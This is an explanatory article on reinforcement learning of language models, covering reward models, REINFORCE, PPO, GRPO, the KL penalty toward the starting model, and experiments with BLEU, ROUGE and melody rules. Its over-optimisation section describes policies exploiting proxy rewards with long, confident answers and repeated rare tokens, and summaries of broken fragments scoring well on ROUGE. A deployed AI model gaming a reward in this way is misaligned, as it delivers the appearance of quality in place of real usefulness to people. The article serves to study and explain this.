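# Reinforcement learning of language models from human feedback and task metrics, and the KL penalty toward the starting model

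## How a language model is trained by reward, and what the KL penalty measures

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates texts, a scoring procedure gives each text a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make texts with high rewards more probable. This stage of training normally comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large body of human writing. The reward can come from a fixed formula, such as a score for translations, from a second neural network fitted to people's judgements, or from an automatic check, such as a run of software tests. When people's judgements are the source, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced as a model trained with this method.

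From 2019 onwards, such training usually also included a penalty that lowers the reward as the model drifts from its state at the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty measures this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### The language model as a policy

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on human judgements, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws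 a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text y in answer to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

For a text of a few hundred tokens, this product is too small to handle conveniently, so programs use its logarithm, which is the sum of the factors' logarithms.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situation is the prompt and the tokens so far, and whose action is the next token. The policy, written π, is the language model being trained. The starting model, written π₀, is a frozen copy of that model as it was before reinforcement learning. Papers also call it the reference model or the initial model.

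The setting for language models is simpler than in most reinforcement learning. A program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart acts many times a second, and every push changes the next state. With language models, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompts usually come from a fixed dataset, the episode ends after one answer, and the whole answer receives one reward, so many implementations treat the entire text as a single action. A language model also starts reinforcement learning with a command of grammar, facts and style that careless training can damage, whereas the pole-balancing program starts from random behaviour and has no existing skill to lose.

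### Likelihood training and what it leaves out

That command comes from likelihood training. A training program takes human-written text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. The program minimises −log π(y|x), averaged over the dataset. Developers first do this on very large collections of text from the web, and then often on a smaller set of example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

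A model can become very good at predicting the next token without producing good whole texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this gap to several causes. The likelihood loss does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, so inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym from the one in the example both count as tokens with the wrong probability. The loss also pushes probability onto every example in the dataset, including the poor ones. During training the model always continues text written by a person, but in use it continues its own output, so an early error can lead to a kind of text that the training data did not contain. Choosing more probable continuations during generation only partly solves these problems. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts and extends the most probable of them,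 often improves quality but can also produce repetitive text.

Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch by scoring the finished text. Because the model's own bad answers receive low rewards, it also gives the model information about what to avoid, which example answers cannot provide.

### Where the reward comes from

The oldest rewards for this purpose are task metrics, which are scores computed by a fixed formula. BLEU, a metric for translation, measures what share of the short word sequences in a machine translation, usually one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, and it gives lower scores to translations that are too short. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, measures the overlap with a human reference summary in single words, word pairs or the longest common sequence, traditionally with the emphasis on how much of the reference the summary recovers.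 Ziegler and colleagues' survey of earlier work dates experiments with both as rewards to 2015 at the latest. Both metrics are quick to compute and need no human judge once the references exist, but they compare wording, so a correct paraphrase can score badly and a false sentence that reuses the right words can score well. When Stiennon and colleagues checked ROUGE against human choices between two summaries, it matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time for summaries from models with supervised fine-tuning only, and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, for summaries from their models trained on human feedback.

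A reward model replaces the formula with a network that learns from people's comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two or more candidate texts and picks the best. Comparisons suit people better than marks out of ten, since in early trials Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It assumes that every text has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

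P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The network usually begins as a copy of a language model, with a small added layer that outputs one number for the whole text. Training then minimises, over all recorded comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen text one point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen text one point below. It falls as the scores come to agree with the labellers' choices. The same idea applies to more than two candidates. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers four texts at a time, so that they had to read the prompt only once for all four, and trained the network to give the chosen text a high share of the sum of e^r over the four, where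 r is a text's score.

The resulting score is an estimate from limited data and has its own biases. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training on such scores gives a policy an incentive to write more than people want.

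For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly, and a reward based on that check is called a verifiable reward. It is typically 1 if the final answer to a math problem matches the known solution, or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the training loop stays the same. These checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but a test suite can still miss a bug, and a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

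The proxy reward is the number that training maximises, whatever its source. The true reward is the quality that number stands for, such as how useful a summary is to its reader. Training needs a proxy because usually no one can compute the true reward for every text.

### From a reward to a change in the model

Suppose that the policy has written an answer and the answer has received a score. The algorithm now has to turn one number into a change to billions of parameters. It cannot trace the score back through the text in the way that likelihood training traces its loss, because drawing a token is a random choice among discrete options. The algorithm REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the difficulty by means of an identity:

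∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here E is the average over texts that the policy generates, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. The identity holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Computing the right-hand side requires sampled texts, their rewards and the model's log probabilities, but not the derivative of the reward, so BLEU or a pass/fail result can serve as the reward even though neither is differentiable.

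In practice, REINFORCE subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of recent texts, from each reward before using it to scale the update. If all rewards lay between 5 and 6, the formula without a baseline would increase the probability of every sampled text by a large amount, and only small differences in these increases would separate better texts from worse ones. With a baseline of 5.5, the update makes texts with rewards above 5.5 more probable and texts with rewards below it less probable. As long as the baseline does not depend on the text it applies to, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes single updates much less noisy.

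Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in OpenAI's early RLHF work, refines this in two ways. It trains an additional network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come, and uses that prediction as the baseline. The advantage, which is the outcome minus the prediction, can then differ from token to token. PPO also reuses each batch of sampled texts for several updates, commonly between one and four according to Lambert. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the texts, so PPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. To prevent large changes, it clips this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.40 at sampling and turned out better than expected becomes more probable, but it stops contributing to the update once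 its probability passes 0.48. If the token turned out worse than expected, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.32.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model, which saves the memory another large network would need. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, and a verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage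 is zero and the reward provides no training signal.

### The KL divergence and the penalised reward

All three algorithms follow the reward wherever it leads. The KL penalty adds a cost for distance from the starting model. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is

KL(π‖π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is the average, over texts sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability. The divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners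 often call it "KL distance".

The order of the models matters because it determines whose texts enter the average. The KL penalty averages over the policy's texts, a direction called reverse KL. It is large when the policy often produces texts that the starting model would almost never produce, and it grows much less when the policy stops producing texts that the starting model would have produced. If the starting model uses two phrasings equally often and the policy always uses the first, the reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Forward KL averages over the starting model's texts and is infinite in this case, because half of those texts have probability zero under the policy. Likelihood training uses the forward direction. Lambert derives in *Lecture 10* that minimising the supervised loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, averaged over texts in the dataset.

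The reverse direction is also more convenient to estimate. An exact calculation would require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible, but the reverse direction is an average over the policy's texts, so it can be estimated from the samples that reinforcement learning already generates at every step. The remaining work is to run the frozen starting model over the same tokens and subtract its log probabilities from the policy's. The forward direction would require separate samples from the starting model.

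Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues build the penalty into the reward of each text:

R = r − β log(π/π₀)

Here r is the proxy reward, π and π₀ are the probabilities of the text under the policy and the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of R over the policy's texts equals the average of r minus β times the KL divergence.

A text of three tokens is enough to follow the arithmetic.

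| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the starting model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Log ratio in nats | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 3.00 |

If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a text, the log ratio is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.30, so a text with a reward model score of 1.0 counts as 0.70 in training. A text that the policy is 20 times less likely to write than the starting model gets a bonus of 0.30, but such texts seldom appear in the policy's samples. The average penalty over all texts the policy could write is never negative, though an estimate from a small sample can be.

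The effect of the coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward. At β = 0.1, one additional point of reward offsets the penalty for ten nats, which is a 22,000-fold increase in a text's probability. If the reward model's scores were spread over a range ten times as wide, the same β would restrain the policy a tenth as much. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on texts from the starting model. Implementations differ in where they apply the penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward token by token, while the standard form of GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

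PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different models. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so it limits how far the policy moves on each batch but not how far it moves over the whole run. If each of ten successive batches raises a token's probability by the 20% that ε = 0.2 allows, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.62. The KL penalty compares the policy with the same frozen model throughout training, so it grows with the total drift. A training run can use either restraint without the other, so knowing that a run used PPO or GRPO is not enough to tell whether it had a KL penalty.

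### Over-optimisation

Drift matters more because the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, a stage of training called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training a series of policies against one reward model with penalties of different strengths and asking people to judge the summaries. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. At the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Quality also peaked and then declined when they optimised for ROUGE, so the problem is not limited to learned rewards.

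An over-optimised policy can earn high proxy rewards even on prompts it has never met, because the fault lies in what the proxy measures. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert describes typical symptoms of over-optimisation as long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that a reward model happens to score highly. He considers verifiable rewards much less prone to the problem than reward models, so training with them may need less protection against it.

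Researchers have defended the KL penalty on several grounds, including that it keeps the policy close to the texts on which the reward model's scores are valid. Lambert and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both note that many recent training recipes nevertheless omit it. The question is what the penalty contributes to the trained model, and for which kinds of reward that contribution justifies constraining the policy.

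## Experiments with translation and summary scores as the reward

The experiments that used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards used other restraints instead of a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to maximize the likelihood of human-written translations or summaries. In several cases, the objective kept a likelihood term, so the model continued to learn from these texts as well as from the reward.

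### Early results with recurrent networks

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks, the usual text generators before today's Transformers, to write headlines for news sentences, translate German subtitles of talks into English, and caption images. REINFORCE never converged in reasonable time from a randomly initialised network, because a random policy choosing among roughly 10,000 words at every position has almost no chance of writing a text that earns a useful score. Their method, MIXER, therefore begins with likelihood training. It then trains the last two or three words of each text with REINFORCE and the words before them with the likelihood loss, and extends the REINFORCE part backwards in steps of the same size until it covers the whole text.

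Compared with likelihood training alone, MIXER raised ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines. It raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 for translations and from 27.8 to 29.16 for captions. The gains depended on the choice of metric. When Ranzato and colleagues measured headlines with BLEU, the model trained on BLEU scored 9.32 and the likelihood model 8.16, but the model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80, even though both metrics count overlaps with the same human headlines.

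*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Yonghui Wu and colleagues, describes a test on far more data, with 36 million sentence pairs for English-French and 5 million for English-German. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. It counts the sequences of one to four words that appear in both the translation and the reference, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each text, and keeps the lower of the two results. After likelihood training had converged, the team maximised the expected reward plus 0.017 times the log probability of the reference translation. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English-French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on English-German.

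Tuning the beam search achieved some of the French gain without reinforcement learning. With a plain beam search for the most probable translation, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. After the team tuned the search to correct for length and for untranslated parts of the source, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank to 0.8 points, from 31.4 to 32.2.

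The Google team then asked people to rate 500 translated sentences from 0 to 6. For ensembles of eight models, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating barely changed, from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations received 4.82. The team acknowledged that 500 sentences might be too few to reveal a small improvement, but the result made them doubt that reinforcement learning improved anything except BLEU, and they left it out of their experiments on Google's production data.

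The damage was clearer in summaries. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence, as the reward. For each article, the model sampled one summary and generated a second by always choosing the most probable word. The second summary's score served as the baseline. They compared likelihood training, reinforcement learning alone, and a mixture of the two losses. For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10.

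| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE score but the worst summaries. Many had sentence fragments towards the end. One, about a Formula 1 race, contained the passage "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 44.00 for the mixture's summary of the same article. Fragments barely lower a ROUGE score as long as their words also occur in the reference. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length. The mixture scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than reinforcement learning alone, but received the best marks on both questions.

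A likelihood term can only partly make up for a poor metric. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used the same kind of mixed loss and reported that a more sensible metric led to a better model, with less weight on the reward.

### Which training choices raise BLEU

By 2018 several groups had reported gains on BLEU with different recipes, and no one had established which parts of a recipe mattered. The choice of loss seemed to matter little: *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) compared several losses that score whole sentences and found that they performed similarly. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, examined the remaining choices one by one on much stronger models. (Yuxiang Wu and Baotian Hu's *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary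 via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), on summaries, is a different paper.)

Wu and colleagues used three translation tasks: English to German, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and English to Chinese and Chinese to English, with about 24 million. They trained Transformers first by maximum likelihood, then with REINFORCE, using the BLEU score of each model's own translations as the reward. BLEU is poorly suited to single sentences because it multiplies the shares of matching word sequences of different lengths, so the score is zero if no four-word sequence matches. They therefore started all match counts at one instead of zero and multiplied the score by the length of the reference. They ran every setting at least five times and reported average BLEU on the test set.

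| Training | English-German | English-Chinese | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| RL, beam search, one final reward | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| RL, beam search, shaped reward | 27.04 | 34.28 | 24.47 |
| RL, random sampling, one final reward | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| RL, random sampling, shaped reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| The same with a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
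| RL, random sampling, shaped reward, likelihood term at α = 0.3 | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Training on translations generated by drawing tokens at random gave higher scores than training on beam search translations on every task, by 0.16 to 0.28 points when the reward was given only at the end of each translation. Beam search produces more accurate translations, but they closely resemble one another. Wu and colleagues suggest that exploring varied translations matters more here than training on the best available ones.

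Reward shaping made almost no difference, at most 0.05 points on any task. Without shaping, REINFORCE credits every token in a translation with the same final score, even the tokens that were mistakes. With shaping, each token's reward is the change in BLEU from adding it to the partial translation, and REINFORCE credits the token with the sum of that reward and all later ones. The rewards add up to the final score, so the best possible policy stays the same.

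Ranzato and colleagues had used a baseline to steady the updates. For theirs, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from the model's internal state, first on its own for 20,000 steps and then together with the translation model. This changed the scores by between −0.04 and +0.02 points. They argue that the effect was small because a translation model concentrates its probability on so few translations that a single sample already represents the average well.

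The largest improvement came from keeping likelihood training in the objective. For a source sentence x with the human reference y*, the model maximises

α · log π(y*|x) + (1 − α) · E[R(y)]

where R is the BLEU reward. At α = 0 this is pure reinforcement learning. Of the values 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, Wu and colleagues found 0.3 the best compromise, and it added 0.16 to 0.32 points to reinforcement learning alone. They did not try α = 1, which would have continued likelihood training for the same number of steps. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of combining the two objectives from that of further practice on the references.

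They then added text in only one language, 4 million Chinese and 7 million English sentences, to the Chinese-English task. They paired each English sentence with a machine translation into Chinese, which served as the source (back-translation). For each Chinese sentence, they used the model's own beam-search translation as the reference. Likelihood training on all of this data scored 26.13, and reinforcement learning with the mixed objective raised it to 26.73, above the 26.40 of the strongest ensemble in the 2017 competition for this language pair. The added text improved the original score of 24.29 by 1.84 points, more than the 0.60 gained from reinforcement learning, but the two gains were largely additive.

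### Whether the reward causes the gains

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that gains of this size come from the reward at all. After likelihood training, a model already gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each position. REINFORCE learns only from the tokens it samples, which are mostly those few. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, no sampled token is made less probable, and the tokens that were already likely are reinforced most often. The distribution would then grow sharper whatever the reward measured. This sharpening might raise BLEU by itself. Choshen and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which sharpening the output probabilities gave gains similar to those of adversarial training, where a second network supplies the reward.

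Sharpening can happen even with a constant reward, for which the average update is zero. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and every draw earns a reward of 1. Drawing the first token raises the internal score that determines its probability by 0.1 units, and drawing the second lowers that same score by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. But each particular sentence and prefix comes up only a few times in training, so in most of these situations only the small upward push occurs.

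Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token to see how far training could raise a better token in the ranking. The vocabulary had 30,715 tokens, and the starting probabilities came from a real translation model. The correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that began as most probable received 1, and all others received 0. In 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. In their actual translation model, the first choice was wrong in about a third of contexts, and in about half of those the correct token ranked fourth or lower. Unlike the simulation, a real network uses the same parameters for every context, so an update for one sentence also changes its behaviour on others, which could help.

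In an experiment with a full German-English model, training with a BLEU reward raised the test-set score from 30.31 to 30.73, while training with a constant reward of 1 for every translation raised it to 30.72. With the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, which means the probability became more concentrated on a few tokens. When the team subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero, which normally speeds up REINFORCE, the model stopped learning.

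Wu and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for the sharpening explanation. Training on beam-search outputs should sharpen a model more than training on random samples, but it produced a smaller gain, which is evidence against sharpening as the whole explanation. In another run, reinforcement learning used only the Chinese sentences without human translations, and the model was rewarded for matching its own earlier beam-search output. BLEU still rose from 24.29 to 25.22, slightly more than it did with the human references. This supports sharpening because the reward contained no information about translation quality beyond what the model had already learned, though the new Chinese sentences may themselves have helped.

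Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test with two models, again translating from German to English. One model was trained on subtitles of talks, then trained with reinforcement learning on the same subtitles. The other was first trained on WMT15, a larger general translation dataset, so the subtitles used for reinforcement learning were new to it. They repeated each run three times and tested both models on held-out subtitles.

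Besides REINFORCE, they tried minimum risk training, which draws several translations of one sentence (here five), rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and raises the group's average reward under the rescaled probabilities. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this procedure does not in general maximise the expected reward. In their three-outcome example, it settles at a parameter value near 0.295 instead of the best value, 0.25.

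| Training | Start on subtitles | Start on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

For the model that was new to subtitles, training with the BLEU reward raised BLEU by several points. The constant reward did not raise BLEU, even though it sharpened this model more than any other setting did, more than doubling the average probability of its top token. Subtracting the running average, which lets an update make poor translations less probable, added almost two points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also counted how often the reference token appeared at each rank in the model's predictions. Sampling with more randomness during training moved more of these tokens out of the lowest ranks, so low-ranked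 tokens are not stuck there as the simulations had suggested.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's evidence is weaker for the model whose reinforcement learning used the same kind of data as its earlier training. Its gains were at most about half a point, and the constant reward raised its top-token probability by only 1%, against 25% for the BLEU reward, so the constant-reward run could not test the effect of sharpening. Choshen and colleagues had also used the same data in both stages. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that a model has little left to learn from a meaningful reward on familiar data, which would explain how a constant reward could match it. Wu and colleagues' gain of 0.43 points on Chinese-English from reinforcement learning alone also came on familiar data. They did no constant-reward run, so it is unknown how much of that gain the reward produced.

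BLEU is both the reward and the test in all these comparisons. This helps in studying the algorithm, because the score is easy to compute, identical for every laboratory and precise enough to compare settings over repeated runs. These comparisons can show that training raises a chosen score and, with a constant-reward control, that the information in the reward is responsible. Wu and colleagues' study has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer the new translations. Human raters saw no improvement from a higher score in the Google team's study, and they judged the higher-scoring texts much worse in Paulus and colleagues' study.

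### What the likelihood term contributes

Reinforcement learning gets information only about texts that the policy writes. If the policy stops using a construction that human translators use, no reward can bring it back, because the samples no longer contain it. A likelihood term still raises the construction's probability, because the references contain it. The term works in the forward direction of the KL divergence, so it acts on strange outputs only indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so making the references more probable makes other texts less probable overall. Paulus and colleagues added the term because the likelihood loss, unlike ROUGE, measures how naturally each word follows the ones before it.

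The published weights can't be compared directly because they depend on the scale of the reward. Google's team weighted the log probability of the reference by 0.017 and the reward by 1. An improvement of 0.1 in GLEU therefore offset a fall of 5.9 nats in the reference's log probability, which makes the reference about 360 times less probable. Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but their reward included the length of the reference. For a reference of 25 tokens, an improvement of 0.1 in BLEU offset 5.8 nats, almost the same as in Google's case. Paulus and colleagues used weights of 0.0016 and 0.9984, so an improvement of 0.1 in ROUGE-L offset about 62 nats. Their summaries were about twice as long as a 25-token sentence, which accounts for only part of the difference. Even with so little weight, the log probability term turned the least readable summaries into the most readable.

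The likelihood term needs a human-written text for every prompt. Translation and news summary datasets supply these references, but a reward may not be the best way to use them. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer continued likelihood training of the WMT15 model on the subtitle references, it reached 29.38 BLEU, more than any of their reinforcement learning runs. They see reinforcement learning as useful mainly when people can judge a translation but no reference exists. The same is true of tasks defined only by human judgement, where a labeller can say which of two answers is better without anyone having written the right one. Without a reference text, there is nothing for a likelihood term to train on. Keeping the model near its data then requires a constraint that applies to texts the policy itself generates, such as a KL penalty toward the starting model.

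## The first penalties for leaving the starting model: melodies, molecules and dialogue

The KL penalty came to language models from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as robots. In KL control, a controller maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy, measured by the KL divergence. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) introduced this penalty for systems that move at random when left alone, because it turns a hard optimisation problem into a linear one. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) showed that the best controller avoids heavily penalised states while deviating as little as possible from the uncontrolled motion. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) used the policy from the previous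 round of training as the prior, so the prior changed along with the policy. None of these works used the prior to preserve what a network had learned from data.

### A frozen copy of the trained network

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, made a trained sequence model the prior. They objected that earlier work, including Ranzato and colleagues' MIXER, used likelihood training only as a starting point and then let reinforcement learning overwrite what the model had learned. That is acceptable if the reward describes the whole task, but otherwise nothing stops the policy from losing whatever the reward leaves out. They did not want to rely on data alone either, since networks trained only to predict the next note tend to wander and repeat themselves, so their method uses the reward to correct chosen faults and the data for everything else.

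For melodies, they first trained a recurrent network with a single layer of 100 cells to predict the next note in tunes from 30,000 songs. They then made three copies. The first stayed frozen and supplied the log probability of each note, as the starting model does in later work. The second, the Q-network, learned to estimate the reward that would follow each possible next note. The third was a slowly updated version of the second, which kept the training targets steady.

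Unlike REINFORCE, this method, Q-learning, trains the network to estimate the values of actions, and the policy follows from those values. The target for a note is its own reward plus a discounted estimate of the best value available at the next step. In the melody experiment the discount factor was 0.5, so a reward two notes later counted for a quarter of its value.

The rewards came from rules in a textbook on composition. A melody earned reward for staying in key, starting on the key's home note, resolving large leaps, and playing and repeating short motifs. It lost reward for repeating a note too often. Jaques and colleagues described the rules as an incomplete measure of a good melody, which is why they wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs. The full objective was

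E[r]/c − KL(π‖π₀)

Multiplying the objective by c gives E[r] − c · KL(π‖π₀), so c serves as the coefficient β. The researchers used c = 0.5 for melodies because the results sounded best to them. At that setting, each point of reward offsets two nats. The 100-point penalty for an excessively repeated note thus offset 200 nats, far more than any ordinary difference in the starting network's log-probabilities. The 3-point reward for a melody with a single highest or lowest note offset 6 nats.

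### A log probability in the reward compared with a KL penalty

A simpler way to use the frozen network is to add its log probability to the reward, making the reward for each note r/c + log π₀. This also favours notes that are likely under the starting model, but it leads to a deterministic policy, which always makes the same choice in the same situation. The policy's average reward is a weighted average of the notes' fixed scores and can't exceed the highest score, so the policy does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring note.

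The KL penalty also contains the term −log π, whose average is the entropy of the policy. Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the task reward is zero everywhere and the starting model gives three notes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Policy | Average log π₀ | Entropy | Sum, equal to −KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first note | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
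| Same probabilities as the starting model | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |

With no task reward, always playing the first note scores better than leaving the model unchanged under the log probability alone, but the unchanged model scores best under the KL penalty. Rawlik and colleagues proved more generally that if only deterministic policies are allowed, the KL problem is the same as ordinary control with the prior's log probability added to the reward. The two objectives differ only when the policy may choose at random, as it must to generate varied texts or melodies.

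Jaques and colleagues compared three learning rules. The first was Q-learning with the log probability in the reward. The second was Ψ-learning, a generalisation of Rawlik and colleagues' algorithm, which includes the entropy term. Q-learning uses the highest value among the possible next notes, while Ψ-learning uses the logarithm of the sum of e^value over all of them, so having several good continuations counts for more than having one. The third, G-learning, has the same objective as Ψ-learning, but its network learns only a correction, which the program adds to the frozen network's log probabilities.

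In practice, the first rule was closer to the other two than the theory suggests. To avoid generating the same melody every time, Jaques and colleagues drew notes at random after training, with probabilities proportional to e^value. For the last note of a melody, which has no future reward to estimate, this gives the same probabilities as the KL penalty would, and for earlier notes the rules differ only in how they value the notes that follow.

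### Results for melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and checked them against the rules.

| Share of notes or melodies | Likelihood only | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps that are resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
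| Melodies starting on the home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

The heavily penalised repeats almost vanished, but the share of melodies with a single highest note fell. Jaques and colleagues attributed this fall to the small reward for having one. Ψ-learning and G-learning produced very different melodies although they share an objective, so how a program implements the penalty can matter a great deal.

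They also trained a network on the music rules with no prior. The average log probability of its notes under the starting model fell to −3.65, a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. The network chose among 38 possible events, so its notes were no more probable than if the starting model had treated all events as equally likely. All three training rules with a prior kept higher log probabilities over three million training steps. This confirms that the prior held the policy closer to the starting model, but training rewarded this same log probability, so the result does not show that the prior improved the melodies.

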